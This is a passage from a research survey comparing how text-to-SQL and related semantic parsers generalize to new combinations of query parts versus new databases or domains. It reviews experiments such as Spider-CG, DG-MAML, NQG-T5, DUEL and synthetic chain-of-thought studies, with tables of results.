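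### Learning one clause at a time

Gan and colleagues went further and trained their systems to translate clauses separately. For each clause, a system reads the whole question but writes only the matching part of the query, and a program then assembles the parts. The system needs the whole question because a clause can be ambiguous on its own. In a question about pets and their owners, a clause about weight may not specify whether the weight is the pet's or the owner's.

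This raised exact match on new composition by 14.7 to 31.5 points across the four systems, compared with training on whole questions in NatSQL. On a new domain, the effect ranged from a loss of 5.7 points, for GNN, to a gain of 3.2. With whole-question training, new composition lowered exact match more than a new domain did for all four systems. After the change in training, a new domain lowered it more for the three RATSQL systems, while the two losses were nearly equal for GNN. Which shift is harder therefore depends on how a system learns as well as on the score used.

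Clause-level training helped less when the databases were also unseen, adding 7.8 to 9.6 points, about a third to a half of what it added for new composition alone. A likely reason is that the appended questions about training databases consist of clauses from the training set. A system that has practiced each clause separately can reuse what it learned, and the program assembles the clauses. For an unseen database, the system still has to translate each clause using unfamiliar names.

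Part of the gain may also come from the annotations. The graduate students corrected some of Spider's queries and replaced others with equivalent ones, so about 10% of the training queries differ between Spider and Spider-SS. Since Spider-CG comes from Spider-SS, systems trained on Spider-SS learned from the same version of the queries as the test uses. That advantage should also appear on questions with neither shift, where the gain was 1.2 to 9.7 points. Subtracting that gain still leaves 13.5 to 21.8 points for new composition, so the annotations don't seem to explain most of the effect.

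A related method had a more even effect across the two shifts. In *Towards Generalizable and Robust Text-to-SQL Parsing*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) trained T5 to write separate parts of a query, such as only the conditions, from the whole question, and then trained the same model to write complete queries. Exact match was 2.4 to 4.0 points higher than published scores for ordinary T5 models on unseen databases, and 1.9 to 5.5 points higher on Shaw and colleagues' compositional splits of Spider.

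Practice with parts of a query can help with both shifts, though far less than Gan and colleagues' method helps with appended clauses. The tests also differ, because Shaw and colleagues divided existing questions while Gan and colleagues made new, longer ones. Gao and colleagues' results also can't show what happens when both shifts occur because, like Gu and colleagues, they count every question with a new schema as "zero-shot", even if its combination of parts is also unusual.

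### What the four sets do not control

The appended questions are also longer and harder than the substituted ones. By Spider's ratings, 65% of the appended questions about training databases are hard or extra hard, compared with 33% of the substituted questions. For unseen databases, the shares are 53% and 24%. T5-Base loses 23.6 points to new composition, but it would probably lose fewer if the two sets were equally difficult.

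The substituted questions can also contain new combinations. If no training query lists the titles of courses with four credits, then "List the courses that carry four credits" is compositional by Gu and colleagues' definition. Gan and colleagues treat substituted questions as in-distribution because the questions' mix of difficulty is similar to Spider's. In effect, the experiment compares familiar amounts of structure with larger amounts, and it has no set in which all the combinations are familiar. A few appended questions even need query templates that appear nowhere in Spider, such as one that uses `or` to join an ordinary condition and a condition on a count.

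The measured loss from a new domain has a similar problem. Substituted questions about training databases reuse clauses from the training set, often word for word, while those about unseen databases contain clauses that are not in the training set. The 14.7-point loss therefore reflects both new schemas and new wording. Freshly written questions about the training databases would be a better baseline.

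The unseen-database scores also come from questions on only 20 databases, a small sample of domains, as in GrailQA. Rai and colleagues saved several versions of T5-Base during training and kept the one that scored highest on Spider's development questions, from which Gan and colleagues made the unseen-database sets. This choice probably favored new domains slightly.

The query notation strongly affects scores. When Gan and colleagues trained RATSQL with GAP on NatSQL instead of SQL, its score on new composition rose from 45.2 to 67.8, a bigger gain than clause-level training later added. The reference queries in Spider-CG come from NatSQL, and converting them to SQL doesn't always reproduce the form that Spider uses. Even for Spider's own training questions, 9.3% of the converted queries fail exact match against the originals. A system trained on Spider's SQL can therefore lose points for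 writing a query in the form it learned. Scoring explains only part of the gain, because NatSQL also makes complex queries easier to write.

Exact match also ignores the values in conditions, so a query for courses taught by Jones passes even if the question was about Smith. By execution accuracy, clause-level training raised the GAP system's score by 8.4 points on new composition and 2.4 points on new domains, compared with 14.7 and 1.7 by exact match. The benefit is still larger for new composition, but by a smaller margin.

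### Changing the structure of the database

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Structural Generalization in Text-to-SQL*, crossed the two kinds of shift differently. They kept each question the same but reorganized the database so that the correct query changed. For instance, the university might replace its `course` table with an `event` table that has a `type` column. The query for "Which courses meet on Friday?" would then need an extra condition, `type = 'course'`. They did this for databases in Spider's training set and for unseen ones.

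RATSQL got 98% of the original training questions right by exact match. Its score was 70% on unseen databases, 61% on reorganized training databases and 45% on databases that were both unseen and reorganized. If the two separate losses added, the combined score would be 32%. If they multiplied, it would be 43%, which is much closer to the actual 45%. T5's four scores were 99%, 59%, 58% and 26%, and its combined score is between the 18% expected from adding the losses and the 34% expected from multiplying them. The baseline is unusually high because both systems had trained on those exact questions and answers, so the losses include whatever the systems had gained from memorizing them.

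A control experiment helps explain the drops. When Li and colleagues reorganized only parts of an unseen database that the query did not use, scores fell by just 2 to 3 points. An unfamiliar layout alone therefore caused little difficulty. The systems failed when a familiar type of question needed a different type of query.

The two shifts seem to occur together only rarely in Spider. Li and colleagues trained a model to predict which keywords, functions and nested queries an SQL query would contain. It got the complete list right for 86% of Spider's development questions without any information about the database, and for 87% with the schema. The outline of a query can usually be predicted from the wording of the question, even for an unseen database. Spider's usual test therefore changes the names much more than the structures. This makes it a fairly clean test of a new domain, but an easier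 one than many real databases would provide.

Scores on other datasets are consistent with this. A RATSQL model trained on Spider got about 70% on Spider's unseen databases but between 0% and 19% on six older datasets, each covering a single database. Those datasets differ from Spider in their questions, query structures and SQL conventions as well as their schemas, so the scores can't show how much each difference contributes to the drop.

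### Conversations and larger models

In a conversation, a user may ask for a list of courses and then modify the query by saying "only the ones on Friday". Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Compositional Generalization in Context Dependent Text-to-SQL Parsing*, collected such modifications from the training data and combined them with other queries. Each query template and each type of modification occurred in training, but the tested combinations did not. All the test questions were about unseen databases.

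On the SPARC-CG benchmark, seven systems answered 62–76% of questions with familiar combinations correctly, but only 17–26% of those with new combinations. Each system's accuracy fell by 44 to 54 points, about twice T5-Base's drop on unseen databases in Spider-CG when a clause was appended. Size alone did not close the gap, since RASAT, which is based on T5-3B, got 22.0% on the new combinations. However, the questions with familiar combinations came from the original dataset, while a T5 model drafted the others and people revised them, so the two groups may differ in more than their combinations. There are also no results for training databases, so we can't tell from these scores whether the losses from the two shifts add up.

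Liu and colleagues found another method that helps mainly with composition. They trained the systems to turn each earlier request in a conversation into its query. On SPARC-CG, this raised scores on new combinations by 3.2 points on average, but by only 0.2 on familiar ones. Most of the improvement came from the weakest system, which rose from 8.9% to 16.4%.

Arora, Bhaisaheb and colleagues (2023), in *Adapt and Decompose*, tested larger models. They considered Spider-CG but chose KaggleDBQA, a set of questions about eight databases from the web, because its data are more realistic and a smaller test costs less to run. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and text-davinci-003 a prompt with 16 worked examples from Spider, and then tried two aids. To help with the new domain, they rewrote the examples to fit the target database and described its contents. To help with composition, they had the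 model divide the question into clauses, write NatSQL for each one and then produce the full query. The table shows execution accuracy:

| Model | Neither aid | Adapted examples | Divided questions | Both aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 24.4 | 25.6 | 30.6 | 33.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 21.1 | 30.6 | 36.4 | 38.0 |

Dividing the questions helped both models more than adapting the examples did. For text-davinci-003, adapting the examples added 9.5 points, dividing the questions added 15.3, and doing both added only 16.9, so the benefits overlapped considerably. With about 180 test questions, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

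This experiment tested the two remedies with and without each other, but it did not vary the two shifts in the same way. Every question was about an unseen database, and Arora and colleagues did not separate questions with new combinations from those with familiar ones. Working through a question in stages may also help with difficult questions whose structure is familiar. The most common error that neither remedy fixed was an extra column. For example, when asked for the most common type of crime, the models returned the right type along with a count.

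Both models are now far behind the leading ones. Repeating the two-by-two test with a current model would be less straightforward than it was with T5-Base. Spider's databases have been public since 2018, so if a model was trained on much of the web, its training data may include the schemas that the test treats as new.

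## Do training methods that help with one help with the other?

Marking the clauses in a question helped T5-Base almost only with compositional shift, while more readable column names helped about equally with compositional and domain shift. Each method relies on something staying the same between training and test. Clause markers rely on familiar phrases keeping their meaning in new sentences, so they help little when the phrases themselves are new. Readable column names rely only on English words meaning the same thing in every database, so they help with both shifts. The same reasoning suggests which shift other training methods should help with, although few researchers have tested one method on both.

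### Simulating the shift during training

Ordinary training adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its errors on one batch of examples after another, without checking whether a step that helps with one kind of material also helps with another. Meta-learning can add that check by simulating the shift during training. Researchers have used nearly the same algorithm for shifts to new databases and to new combinations.

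Wang, Lapata and Titov (2020), in *Meta-Learning for Domain Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, simulated new databases with a method they call DG-MAML. Let θ be the model's parameters, α a small step size and L(θ) the loss, which falls as the model gives the correct queries higher probability. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Pick two groups of training databases, the source and the target, with no database in both.
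2. Draw a batch of 12 questions and their queries from each group.
3. Make a trial copy of the model and move it in the direction that reduces the loss on the source batch: θ′ = θ − α∇L_source(θ).
4. Add the original model's loss on the source batch to the trial copy's loss on the target batch: L_source(θ) + L_target(θ′).
5. Discard the trial copy and change the original parameters in the direction that reduces this sum.

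For a small α, the sum is approximately

L_source(θ) + L_target(θ) − α ∇L_source(θ) · ∇L_target(θ)

Ordinary training on both batches would reduce only the first two terms. The dot product in the last term is positive when a step that helps with the source databases also helps with the target databases. For example, if the model had two parameters, and the source gradient were (1, 2) and the target gradient (2, 1), the dot product would be 4 and the trial step would lower the target loss by about 4α. If the target gradient were (2, −1) instead, the dot product would be 0 and the trial step would hardly change the target loss.

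Suppose the small parser's source batch is about courses and its target batch is about a hospital. Learning to start every query with `SELECT title` would help with many course questions but not with hospital questions. Learning to choose the column whose name resembles a word in the question would help with both, so DG-MAML favors it.

Conklin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize*, kept the update but changed how they chose the batches. They picked the first batch at random. For each example in it, they added one to the second batch, choosing a similar example about half the time and a random one otherwise. A similar example tends to have many of the same words in a different arrangement. They tried three measures of similarity: how many word edits turn one sentence into the other, how many word sequences the sentences share, and how many pieces of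 structure their logical forms share. By the last measure, the closest matches to "The girl changed a sandwich beside the table" include "A sandwich changed" and "The girl changed". Memorizing the long phrase as a unit doesn't help a model with these shorter sentences.

DG-MAML requires researchers to know in advance that the test will involve new databases. Conklin and colleagues' method doesn't require such knowledge, but it does assume that memorizing long phrases is what prevents generalization. They also included a control in which the second batch was entirely random:

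| Test and model | Ordinary training | Random second batch | Chosen second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, unseen databases, without BERT | 56.4 | – | 58.5 |
| Spider, unseen databases, with BERT | 66.8 | – | 68.9 |
| Chinese Spider, unseen databases, without BERT | 31.0 | – | 35.5 |
| COGS, transformer | 58.6 | 64.4 | 66.7 |
| COGS, recurrent network | 34.5 | 36.4 | 41.0 |
| SCAN, average of MCD splits, recurrent network | 22.7 | 28.9 | 31.4 |
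| SCAN, average of MCD splits, transformer | 2.7 | 3.1 | 6.0 |

For the transformer on COGS and the recurrent network on SCAN, the random batch alone produced about 70% of the gain. Much of the benefit therefore came from checking each step on other examples, whether or not those examples simulated a new combination. Other training details can matter more than either method. Conklin and colleagues' ordinary transformer scored 58.6% on COGS, compared with 35% for Kim and Linzen's.

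Wang and colleagues' main experiments have no such control, so the table can't show how much of DG-MAML's gain depends on keeping the databases separate. DG-MAML also improved accuracy by 1.1 points when the parser had trained on every database in the test, about half its gain on unseen databases, which suggests that part of the effect is general here too.

Other results suggest that DG-MAML also strengthens the links between words and columns. DG-MAML helped more on Chinese Spider than on the English version, and in Chinese Spider the questions are in Chinese and the schemas in English, so matching words by spelling doesn't work. When Wang and colleagues removed the word-matching features from their English parser, its average score fell from 55.6% to 38.2%, and DG-MAML then raised it to 43.5%. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from the parser's internal representations which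 columns a query would use. The classifier's F1 score on unseen databases was 72.1% with DG-MAML and 70.2% without.

Better links might also help with new combinations, as readable column names did. But Wang and colleagues did not test new combinations, and Conklin and colleagues did not test new domains. So although researchers can use the same algorithm for both shifts, these results do not show that training for one improves the other.

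### Learning a grammar

Shaw and colleagues' grammar-learning program, NQG, relies on much stronger assumptions. It starts with one rule for each training example and looks for general rules that can replace several specific ones. It adds a rule if doing so shortens the combined description of the grammar and the data, as long as the grammar can still produce every training example. In SCAN, one of the resulting rules turns "A after B" into the actions for B followed by the actions for A. When a sentence has several possible analyses, a network based on BERT chooses among them.

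This works when each phrase in a sentence corresponds to one continuous piece of the output. SCAN's commands have this property and GeoQuery's nested functions come close, but SQL often lacks it. In "How many courses does Smith teach on Friday?", "how many" affects the beginning of the query, while "Smith" and "on Friday" affect the end. On Spider, NQG mostly learned rules that replace a table name, column name or value in an otherwise fixed query, so it answered almost no questions correctly, even when the training and test sets shared databases.

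NQG would probably fail on new domains even with a simpler query language. It can analyze a question only if its rules contain the question's words, and no rule learned from questions about courses contains "flights" or produces `origin`. This strictness helps with new combinations, because NQG answers only when its rules fit, and those answers are usually right.

Shaw and colleagues therefore built a hybrid, NQG-T5, which uses the grammar's answer if there is one and T5's answer otherwise. The table shows percentages for the version with T5-Base:

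| Test | Questions the grammar answers | Correct among those | T5-Base alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 100 | 100 | 14.4 | 100 |
| SCAN, MCD | 100 | 100 | 15.4 | 100 |
| GeoQuery, standard | 80.2 | 95.7 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| GeoQuery, TMCD | 43.7 | 94.1 | 54.3 | 56.6 |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.3 | 86.4 | 39.1 | 52.2 |
| Spider, random, shared databases | 1.5 | 87.5 | 82.0 | 81.8 |
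| Spider, TMCD, shared databases | 0.6 | 85.7 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Spider, unseen databases | – | – | 57.1 | 57.1 |

On GeoQuery, the hybrid beats T5 alone by 13.1 points on the length split but by only 2.3 on the TMCD split, although the grammar answers about the same share of questions in each. Judging by the scores, T5 alone got about 89% of those questions right on the TMCD split, but only about 56% on the length split. The grammar mainly makes up for T5's difficulty with long outputs. On Spider, the hybrid is essentially T5, so its good score on unseen databases isn't evidence that a grammar helps with new domains.

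### Carrying the skill to another task

If composition were a general skill, a model that learned it in one task might use it in another. Zhu, Shaw and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Learning to Generalize Compositionally by Transferring Across Semantic Parsing Tasks*, using COGS, GeoQuery and SCAN, which differ in subject and kind of output.

Zhu and colleagues' method, DUEL, uses both the training and test portions of a compositional split from an earlier task. T5 has an encoder, which represents the input sentence, and a decoder, which writes the output. DUEL updates the decoder on the training portion with the encoder fixed, then updates the encoder on the test portion with the decoder fixed, and repeats this many times. The encoder therefore has to represent new combinations in a way that a decoder trained only on the old ones can use. Zhu and colleagues then kept the encoder, reset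 the decoder and fine-tuned both on the new task's training data.

They compared DUEL with no earlier task at all and with ordinary training on the same earlier data, pooled without regard to the split. These are T5-Base's scores:

| Final test | Earlier task | No earlier task | Pooled data | DUEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoQuery, TMCD | SCAN, MCD | 52.5 | 54.3 | 57.8 |
| GeoQuery, TMCD | COGS | 52.5 | 52.5 | 53.8 |
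| GeoQuery, length | SCAN, length | 38.6 | 39.1 | 45.0 |
| SCAN, MCD | GeoQuery, TMCD | 15.4 | 16.9 | 21.3 |
| COGS, new structures | GeoQuery, TMCD | 2.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 |

The skill seems to transfer a little, mostly between similar types of split. The largest gain on GeoQuery's length split came from learning to handle longer commands in SCAN. The TMCD split has only 440 test questions, though, so the best gain there is about 23 more correct answers.

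In another, less encouraging experiment, Zhu and colleagues made ten versions of COGS with the same sentence structures but different names, nouns and verbs. After DUEL, the model averaged 79.3% on the new structures in these versions. When they then fine-tuned it on the original COGS, it scored only 5.2% on the same structures. The model's ability to handle these structures hardly transferred to a different vocabulary.

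The model trained on COGS's own vocabulary before the final test, so this wasn't a test of a new domain. A parser given a new database gets no such training. The result therefore gives reason to doubt that learning to recombine parts in one domain would be enough for recombining them in another.

### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning seems less tied to either shift, because it needs only a way to check the final answer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu compared a simple reward, which was 1 for an exactly correct output and 0 otherwise, with one that gave partial credit for the right parts and structure. The two worked about equally well. Llama scored about 5 points higher with the partial-credit reward on SCAN's length split, but the simple reward did slightly better on COGS. The simple reward contains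 no information about composition, so researchers could use it unchanged for new domains, but Fu and Liu tested only new combinations.

*KBQA-R1* applied a similar method to GrailQA, rewarding the model mainly for the F1 score of its final answer. The system uses the same basic steps as KBQA-o1 but scores 4.9 points higher on new combinations and 9.1 points higher on new domains. Reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of that difference. When the model proposes a relation, the system compares it with the relations that the entity actually has in Freebase and substitutes a close match or returns a list of alternatives. This helps with unfamiliar names regardless of how the model was trained.

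Both systems went through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Fu and Liu found that training was unstable without the supervised step. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) likewise reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to an 8-billion-parameter model did not consistently beat supervised fine-tuning.

### Practicing single steps or whole tasks

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can learn to combine operations by practicing them one at a time. They used tasks on data structures such as lists and search trees, where a program can check every answer. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed task requires a series of insertions and deletions. They trained separate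 copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the two kinds of task for the same number of training steps, using problems of length 5 to 10, and tested them on problems of length up to 30.

Training on composed tasks improved performance on those tasks and generally maintained or improved performance on single steps. Models trained on single steps often got better at those steps but improved little or not at all on composed tasks. The difference was greatest when the model had to solve separate branches of a problem and merge the results. Every model performed almost perfectly on the single steps of these problems, but the accuracy of the one trained on single steps quickly fell to nearly zero on the whole task as problems grew longer.

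Part of the reason is that errors accumulate. Suppose a task inserts the numbers 1 to 20 in order, and a model makes a mistake only on the last insertion. Its error rate is 5% when the 20 insertions are tested separately, but it fails the full task every time. He et al. prove that the failure rate on composed tasks is at most C × ε, where ε is the error rate on single steps. C is larger when situations that arise in a long task are rare in single-step training, and under their assumptions it is at least the number of steps.

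The model trained on composed tasks also outperformed the untrained version on trees that were more lopsided or more balanced than those in training, and on graphs with more or fewer connections. But when it had to build two-dimensional versions of familiar structures, which require operations it hadn't seen in training, the gains were small, and training directly on those tasks worked much better.

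Gains were also modest when He and colleagues presented familiar tasks as stories about clinic appointments or space travel. Of their tests, this one comes closest to a new domain, because it describes a familiar problem in unfamiliar vocabulary. Composed-task training therefore seems to help most when both the operations and the way they are described stay the same.

Two other studies find limits on what reinforcement learning transfers. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that wrote simulation programs went from almost no success to 60–70% on new combinations of skills, but stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. *OMEGA* (2025) found much weaker transfer to combinations of separately practiced math skills, and almost none to problems that needed a new strategy. In both studies, the training helped least when the solution required something absent from practice, though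 a new strategy isn't the same as a new domain.

### A method that helps with one and hurts the other

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, measured both shifts in one controlled experiment. They invented biographies and asked questions that follow a chain of relations, such as what occupation the business partner of a newspaper's chief editor has. The prompt supplies some of the facts, and the model must recall the rest from training.

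Like Gu and colleagues, they divided the test questions into familiar chains, new chains of familiar relations, and chains with at least one relation that no training question used. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B in two ways. One version trained on questions that mixed remembered and supplied facts, as the test did. The other trained on questions that used only remembered facts or only supplied ones:

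| Fine-tuning questions | Familiar chains | New combinations | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered and supplied facts separately | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| Remembered and supplied facts mixed | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |

Training on mixed questions raised accuracy on new combinations by 48 points but lowered it on unseen relations by nearly 6. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, since the test included 918 questions about unseen relations. Much of the gain on new combinations probably came from practicing the same type of question as the test. The mixed training set was also about twice as large, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

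Cheng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on mixed questions. This greatly improved the model trained on the two skills separately, including on unseen relations, but hardly changed the model already trained on mixed questions. This fits He and colleagues' results, because the successful model also eventually practiced whole tasks. The order of training mattered. Supervised training on the separate skills, followed by reinforcement learning on the whole task, helped with both shifts.

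However, the unseen relations had ordinary English names such as "advisor", which the model already knew from pretraining. The test is therefore easier than one that uses a database with obscure column names.

### Which methods help with both

Few training methods have scores for both shifts from the same experiment. The table compares the changes, in points, for the clearest cases, including three from earlier experiments on Spider-CG and GrailQA:

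| Change in training or input | New combinations | New domains or relations |
|---|---|---|
| Clause-level training, four parsers on Spider-CG | +14.7 to +31.5 | −5.7 to +3.2 |
| Cleaner tokenization, T5-Base on Spider-CG | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| BERT instead of GloVe, generating model on GrailQA | +17.5 | +26.2 |
| Mixed instead of separate questions, Qwen on invented biographies | +48.1 | −5.7 |

Methods that give a model more knowledge of words, or make that knowledge easier to access, helped with both shifts, while clause-level training helped almost only with new combinations. The evidence for this is fairly good for text-to-SQL parsers built before 2024, but it comes from a handful of models and datasets.

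DG-MAML, Conklin and colleagues' version of it, DUEL, and Fu and Liu's reinforcement learning each have scores for only one of the two shifts. DG-MAML may help only with new domains, though its small gain on familiar databases suggests otherwise. Cheng and colleagues' two-stage training has the most direct evidence of helping with both shifts, but that evidence comes only from small models answering questions about invented people.

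## What must the training data contain for each to succeed?

Researchers can also keep the training method fixed and vary the data. To do this properly they have to know everything a model has seen, so most of these experiments train small models from scratch on strings of letters or on pictures. The results are easier to interpret than text-to-SQL scores, but the tasks are less like ordinary language.

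### When the parts determine every combination

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, looked for conditions under which a model that fits its training data must also get every new combination right. They describe each example by K components, z₁ to z_K. A function φ_k turns component k into a piece of the output, and a composition function C joins the pieces:

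f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

Their running example is a picture of two colored shapes. Here z₁ and z₂ each give the position, size, color and outline of one shape, φ₁ and φ₂ each draw one shape, and C lays one drawing over the other.

Let P be the training distribution and Q the test distribution. A model that matches f on P also matches it on Q if these conditions hold:

- The model has the same form as f and uses the same C.
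- Every value of every component that occurs in the test also occurs in training. In symbols, supp P(z_k) = supp Q(z_k) for each k, where the support (supp) is the set of values that can occur.
- For each value of a component, the training examples vary the other components enough to reveal the whole piece. If the front shape always covers the left half of the back shape, no amount of data shows what that half looks like. Formally, the derivatives of C with respect to the piece, summed over a finite set of such examples, must have full rank.
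- The functions are smooth enough, and the model has the right pieces for at least one training example.

For example, let C be addition, with φ₁(z₁) = z₁² and φ₂(z₂) = 3z₂. The model is given C but not φ₁ or φ₂, and it trains only on inputs where z₁ or z₂ is close to 0. With z₂ at 0, the output f rises from 0 to 4 as z₁ goes from 0 to 2. With z₁ at 0, it rises from 0 to 3 as z₂ goes from 0 to 1. Because C is addition, neither change depends on the other component, so f(2, 1) must be 4 + 3 = 7, even though the training data contained nothing near that point. Wiedemer and colleagues' proof uses slopes in the same way. The slope of f along z₁ is the slope of φ₁, which determines φ₁ up to a constant, and the one known example supplies the constant.

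Suppose that training skips every z₁ between 1 and 1.5. The slope of φ₁ in that range is unknown, and infinitely many smooth curves could fill the gap with no training error, so the data don't determine f(1.2, 1), or even f(1.2, 0). The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for an unseen part, though it doesn't imply that a model must fail on one. Wiedemer and colleagues point out that a model built to treat a shape the same way wherever it appears might cope with some missing positions. Similarly, in the Denver question, the model has to rely on its knowledge of English to handle the missing column `origin`.

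They tested the theory by training networks to draw pictures from the components. In the table, 1 means a perfect picture and 0 means one no better than the average of all pictures:

| Training pictures | Network | Familiar kinds of picture | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all combinations | Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Mostly one shape varied at a time | Ordinary | 0.95 | −0.50 |
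| Mostly one shape varied at a time | C built in | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Same, with some positions missing | C built in | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Shapes always in similar configurations | C built in | 0.87 | 0.59 |

The second and third rows use the same kind of training data, so having all the parts was not enough for an ordinary network. When the training data lacked some positions, errors rose exactly at those positions. The last row breaks the condition that the data must reveal the whole piece, because the front shape hides too much of the back one. In another experiment, however, a network did well even though no training data could have met that condition, so the conditions, though sufficient, are not all necessary.

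### Small language models on four levels of novelty

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues trained language models from scratch on two operations on strings of letters. F1 moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter of the string to the end. When told to apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, the model has to write the intermediate string, NCCY, and then the answer, CCYN. Writing out intermediate steps is called chain-of-thought reasoning.

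The table shows how often the whole output was right at each level. Edit distance measures how much of the output would have to change to make it right, with 0 for a perfect output:

| Level | Example of training sequences | Example of test sequence | Exactly right | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | F1 F2 | F1 F2 | 100% | 0 |
| New composition | F1 F1, F1 F2, F2 F1 | F2 F2 | 0.01% | 0.13 |
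| Partly new | F1 F1 | F1 F2 | 0% | 0.17 |
| Wholly new | F1 F1 | F2 F2 | 0% | 0.30 |

New compositions were practically as hard as new operations when scored by exact match, but the outputs, measured by edit distance, got steadily worse as the test moved away from the training data.

On new compositions, the models always got the intermediate string right but then got the final answer wrong. In one case, a model that had trained only on F1 followed by F2 had to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC, but then applied F2 and answered HFCU instead of HUSP.

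The training data make this mistake easy to learn. In the table's example of a new composition, F2 is always followed by F1 in training. A model that always applies F1 after F2, whatever the second instruction is, makes no training errors but fails the test in the way Zhao and colleagues observed. With only two operations, withholding any one of the four sequences creates such a pattern. Zhao and colleagues later added a third operation, which reverses the string, but again used only two operations at a time. Accuracy on new compositions stayed below 10%.

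Zhao and colleagues also tried to put the levels into a formula. Their complexity score is

T = α × (new letters) + β × (new operations) + γ × (1 if the sequence is new, otherwise 0)

where α, β and γ are positive weights, and a letter counts as new if it never appeared in that position in training. With familiar letters, the four levels in the table score 0, γ, β + γ and 2β + γ. They prove that the chance of success falls exponentially once T is large enough, but the proof assumes that each new item multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below 1, which is most of the conclusion.

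Their other theorem bounds the test error by the training error plus a term that grows with the total variation distance between the training and test data. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no examples in common. It is therefore 1 both for a test containing only new compositions and for a test containing only new operations. At that distance the bound is higher than the largest possible error, so the theorem can't be used to predict which test should be harder.

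### Whether this applies to large models

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a blog post about the first version of this work, Goedecke objected that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about reasoning models. Goedecke also argued that the task is computation rather than reasoning, since the model follows a fixed procedure and never has to choose between approaches. Goedecke added that real reasoning models work in natural language, where they can change course with a word like "wait". Finally, the experiment includes no comparison with people, who also do worse outside their own field.

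The objection about computation matters less for composition than for the larger claim that reasoning is a "mirage", because applying F2 twice is a fair test of recombination whether or not it counts as reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues have partly answered the objection about size. A later version of their paper includes models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, with similar results, and two larger pretrained models fine-tuned on the task. On new compositions, LLaMA3-8B got 8.52% right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%. Both got 0% at the next two levels. But the fine-tuning covered about 3 million examples, counting repeats, all made from very few sequences, so even a capable model had ample opportunity to learn the pattern that fails on the test. The experiment shows what narrow fine-tuning can do to these models, but gives little evidence of what they could do with a clear description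 of F1 and F2.

Other experiments also suggest that the failure isn't general. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), very small models that wrote out their steps generalized beyond their training data, especially to cases between those they had seen, and nearly always beat models that gave only an answer. *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them* (2025) reports that large models fine-tuned on several thousand examples of unfamiliar rules applied those rules in new domains. Zhao and colleagues' own models quickly learned an unseen sequence after fine-tuning on about 0.015% of the unseen data.

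### New sequences that compute old functions

Zhao and colleagues trained models only on F1 followed by F2, then asked them for F2 followed by F1. The models' final answers were always right, but their intermediate strings were always wrong. They had still applied F1 and then F2, as in training, and their answers were right only because APPL becomes CCYN in either order, as the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result.

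In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) define two sequences of operations, F and F′, as composition equivalent over a set of inputs S if F(x) = F′(x) for every x in S. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most common letter gives the same result as taking the most common letter and then sorting that single letter. A model trained on only one of these sequences can pass a test on the other by using the function it already knows, even though the test appears to require composition.

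To measure the effect, they trained small transformers on sequences of two to six operations. "Direct" models learned to write only the final output, while "step-by-step" models also learned to write the intermediate ones. One set of six operations consisted of random letter substitutions, chosen so that no two sequences computed the same function. On new sequences of the same length as those in training, direct models got none right at any length, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect. The direct models had still learned the training sequences well and could apply them to new strings.

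Pruthi and colleagues then added an operation that does nothing. Direct models now also performed nearly perfectly on new sequences of the same length, because moving this operation to another position makes a sequence count as new without changing the function it computes.

Their other set of operations, which included sorting, extracting vowels and finding the most common letter, had many natural equivalences. Here they varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training. These are the scores of direct models on sequences of six operations:

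| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

Gemma-3-1B, a pretrained model that they fine-tuned on the same task, followed the same trend.

The result depends on a strict definition of overlap. Pruthi and colleagues linked any two sequences that gave the same output for at least 1% of random inputs, and treated any chain of linked sequences as one class. When they required agreement on 95% of inputs, accuracy at "0%" overlap was 84%, because the training data still contained many sequences that nearly matched those in the test. A designer who removes only exact duplicates could greatly overestimate how well a direct model composes.

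Writing out the steps doesn't entirely prevent shortcuts. When equivalences were available, step-by-step models sometimes reached the right output through wrong intermediate strings. This never happened with the letter substitutions, which had no equivalences.

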